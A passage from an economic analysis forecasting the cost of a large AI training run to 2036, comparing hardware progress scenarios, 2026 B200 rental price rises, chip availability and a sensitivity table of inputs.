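| Case | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic rule (41% a year) | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
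| Flat transistor cost, design gains only (26% a year) | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Measured trend (49% a year) | 1.54 | 1.04 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Long shortage | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 1.30 | 0.61 |

Under the classic rule, wafer costs hold steady while density doubles every two years, so the cost per transistor halves. For the cost of training to fall as fast, designers would have to use all the extra transistors for arithmetic, and Nvidia would have to sell each faster chip at the old price. Memory bandwidth would also have to keep up, which it hasn't so far.

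If Nvidia instead used the extra density to make the same chip smaller, the selling price would fall by only 2 or 3 percent by 2030, because the logic dies are a small part of the cost. The rule is therefore very unlikely to come true as a description of manufacturing. Its numbers could still be right by coincidence, since Del Sozzo and colleagues measured 41 percent a year for Nvidia's chips over 18 years.

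The design-only case assumes that better wafers contribute nothing and that design gives the tenfold gain in ten years that Dally expects. This is optimistic for 16-bit arithmetic, where speed per transistor hasn't improved since the H100. Without any design gains, the run would still cost $1.54 billion in 2030. A developer could reduce the cost by training in 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles chip speed, a one-time gain equivalent to three years of progress at 26 percent a year.

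The measured trend will continue only if performance per dollar makes two more jumps like the one from the H100 to Blackwell. If it continues at all, Epoch AI's confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent a year after inflation would give a cost of $0.20 billion to $0.45 billion in 2030. A forecast in nominal dollars should use Epoch AI's nominal rate of 45 percent, which gives $0.35 billion.

In the shortage case, chips keep improving, but rents rise in proportion to speed, so the chips' owners keep the benefit. The price of a given amount of computing stays at its December 2026 level until 2028, when new fabs and memory lines should start to ease the shortage. It then falls to the design-only path by 2030. This requires demand to exceed supply for two more years. Dong quotes a16z's partners as saying that key components are already booked into 2028, and that a leading memory maker needs three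 years of output to fill its existing orders. The partners were announcing a fund that invests in AI infrastructure, so they had an incentive to stress scarcity.

There is other evidence against a long shortage besides the unsold servers that The Information reported. Parekh suggests that curbs on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia could free capacity for American developers. Phillips quotes an economist at the payments company Ramp who says that the companies that use AI the most are also slowing their spending on it the most.

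The three hardware trends give training costs within a factor of two of one another in 2030. In 2028, training costs four times as much in the shortage case as under the measured trend. The cost of a run in the next two years therefore depends much more on whether the shortage lasts than on which hardware trend is right.

### How much progress the 2026 rents undid

B200 rents rose by about 120 percent between January and late October 2026, a factor of 2.2. Logarithms convert this to years of hardware progress:

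log 2.2 ÷ log 1.49 ≈ 2.0 years

If chip makers improve their chips by 49 percent a year, they need two years to make up for what renters lost in about ten months. At 40 percent a year, which better fits 8-bit and 16-bit training, they need 2.3 years.

Baseten's price rose 94 percent on renewal, equivalent to 1.7 years of progress. Longer commitments gave some protection. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* ("B200 spot rents in November up 28 percent on half a year earlier") cites Silicon Data figures showing that, from May to November, B200 prices rose 28 percent for short-term rentals, 22 percent for 12-month contracts and 14 percent for 24-month contracts. At 49 percent a year, those increases are equivalent to about seven, six and four months of progress.

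Few people predicted how far B200 rents would rise. TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026) ("B200 rents slip, and Kalshi traders doubt they will regain their high") reported in June that Ornn's B200 price had fallen from its May 30 record of $6.11, and that traders on the prediction market Kalshi thought it unlikely to return to that level. By November 8 the price was about $9.95, 63 percent above the old record.

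### Whether the chips are available

To finish in 100 days, the run needs:

309 million chip-hours ÷ 2,400 hours ≈ 129,000 B200s

That is the computing power of about 290,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures imply that all the AI chips sold in 2025 had the power of roughly 16 million H100s, so the run would use just under 2 percent of that power for 100 days. Colossus 2, the largest known site, could do the run in about 20 days.

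For a company that doesn't already have a large cluster, 2 percent is a lot. SemiAnalysis reported that by March 2026 it was becoming impossible to rent H100s, H200s or B200s for any length of time. In June, Baseten's chief executive said the wait for 1,000 newly bought GPUs was 12 to 15 months. The training run needs 129,000.

The purchase price of the chips is also an obstacle. They cost $6.8 billion to buy, at $52,500 each including their share of the servers. That is seven times what the run costs their owner. The ratio was higher for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate that its hardware cost $800 million to acquire, while the run itself used up $40 million in hardware value and energy.

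Renting doesn't fully avoid the upfront cost. IREN, which builds data centres and rents out the chips in them, now asks customers to prepay 45 to 55 percent of the cost of the GPUs, according to Cape Fear Advisors. For 129,000 chips at $35,000 each, that is $2.0–2.5 billion before training starts, more than the base-case cost of the whole run. A table of costs by year can make a run look affordable to companies that could never get the chips.

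### Which input matters most

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others alone. The last column is the highest cost in 2030 divided by the lowest.

| Input | Range | Effect on the 2030 cost |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing per dollar | 10% to 49% a year | 3.4× |
| Price per hour for the same chip | $3.14 to $8.92 | 2.8× |
| Number format | 8-bit or 16-bit | 2× |
| Utilisation | 30% to 50% | 1.7× |
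| Electricity price | doubles | 1.08× |
| Memory price | doubles | 1.05× |
| Wafer price | doubles | 1.01× |

(The last three rows are for an owner, and they assume that Nvidia passes on its extra costs dollar for dollar. If it kept its price at a fixed multiple of cost, doubling the memory price would add about 25 percent and doubling the wafer price about 8 percent.)

The ranking depends on the date of the run. The growth rate compounds, so its effect is a factor of only 1.4 after one year but 21 after ten. Rents go up and down with the market and don't compound. With these ranges, the growth rate overtakes the rental price as the largest source of uncertainty after:

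log 2.84 ÷ log (1.49 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 3.4 years

Forecasts of training cost should therefore focus mainly on the rental market for a run in 2028 and on chip design for a run in 2036. Wafer prices help little in predicting the cost of either run.

### The range to report

A careful forecaster, standing in December 2026, could give something like this for the same 16-bit run:

| Date of the run | Low | Central | High |
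|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | $0.7 billion | $1.2 billion | $3 billion |
| End of 2030 | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion | $2 billion |
| End of 2036 | $20 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

The low figures start from the owner's cost and assume growth of 49 percent a year. The central figures start from the $5 contract and assume 30 percent. The high figures start from the short-term price and assume 10 percent. The first high figure is rounded up because Ornn's B200 price rose 40 percent in the three months to early December. Switching to 8-bit training would roughly halve every number in the table.

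The ranges are meant to contain the true cost about four times in five. That figure is a judgement, because the data on AI chips don't go back far enough to test a ten-year forecast. The high end of the range is about 4 times the low end after one year, 10 times after four years and 50 times after ten. The one-year range is this wide because B200 rental prices more than doubled in less than a year.

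### What should change the forecast

Some observations would move these numbers more than others:

| Observation | Latest reading | What would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One-year and two-year rental contracts | For the B200, up 22% and 14% between May and November | A fall towards the owner's cost of about $3 an hour would rule out the long shortage |
| HBM contract prices | Average of $3.70 per gigabit forecast for 2027 | A lower price in the contracts for 2028 would mean that memory supply is catching up |
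| Packaging capacity | About 130,000 wafers a month | If it stays well below 200,000 through 2027, the shortage case becomes more likely |
| Wafer price against density | At N2, price up 11–20% and density up 15% | A node whose density grows much faster than its wafer price would make cheaper transistors a source of progress again |
| Speed per dollar of new chips, in a format used for training | At 8 bits, the GB300 is 12% worse than the GB200 | Over two years, a gain of 2.2 times fits the measured trend and 1.6 times fits design gains only |
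| Interest on AI companies' debt | 7% on most of CoreWeave's debt, 15–16% on its newer bonds | Paying 15% would add about 60 cents to the owner's hourly cost |

The rental contracts deserve the most weight for the next two years. They are also relevant to the owner's cost, which depends on how long a chip keeps its value. Sternstein (2026), in *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter from a16z, compared Ornn's prices with a steady write-off over six years. In October every chip model was renting for 9 to 143 percent more than the write-off implied, although the A100 and H100 had rented for less than it implied for most of their lives. If rents stay this high, a five-year write-off overstates what the training run costs an owner.

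Forecasters can also look up what the market expects. In April, Silicon Data launched a forward curve, a set of prices for renting GPUs at future dates. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that long contracts on this curve were not always cheaper than on-demand chips, because some buyers paid extra to be sure of getting chips. If prices for 2028 are well below short-term prices, buyers expect the shortage to end. They could be wrong, as the Kalshi traders were, but forecasters who disagree with the curve should be able to explain why.
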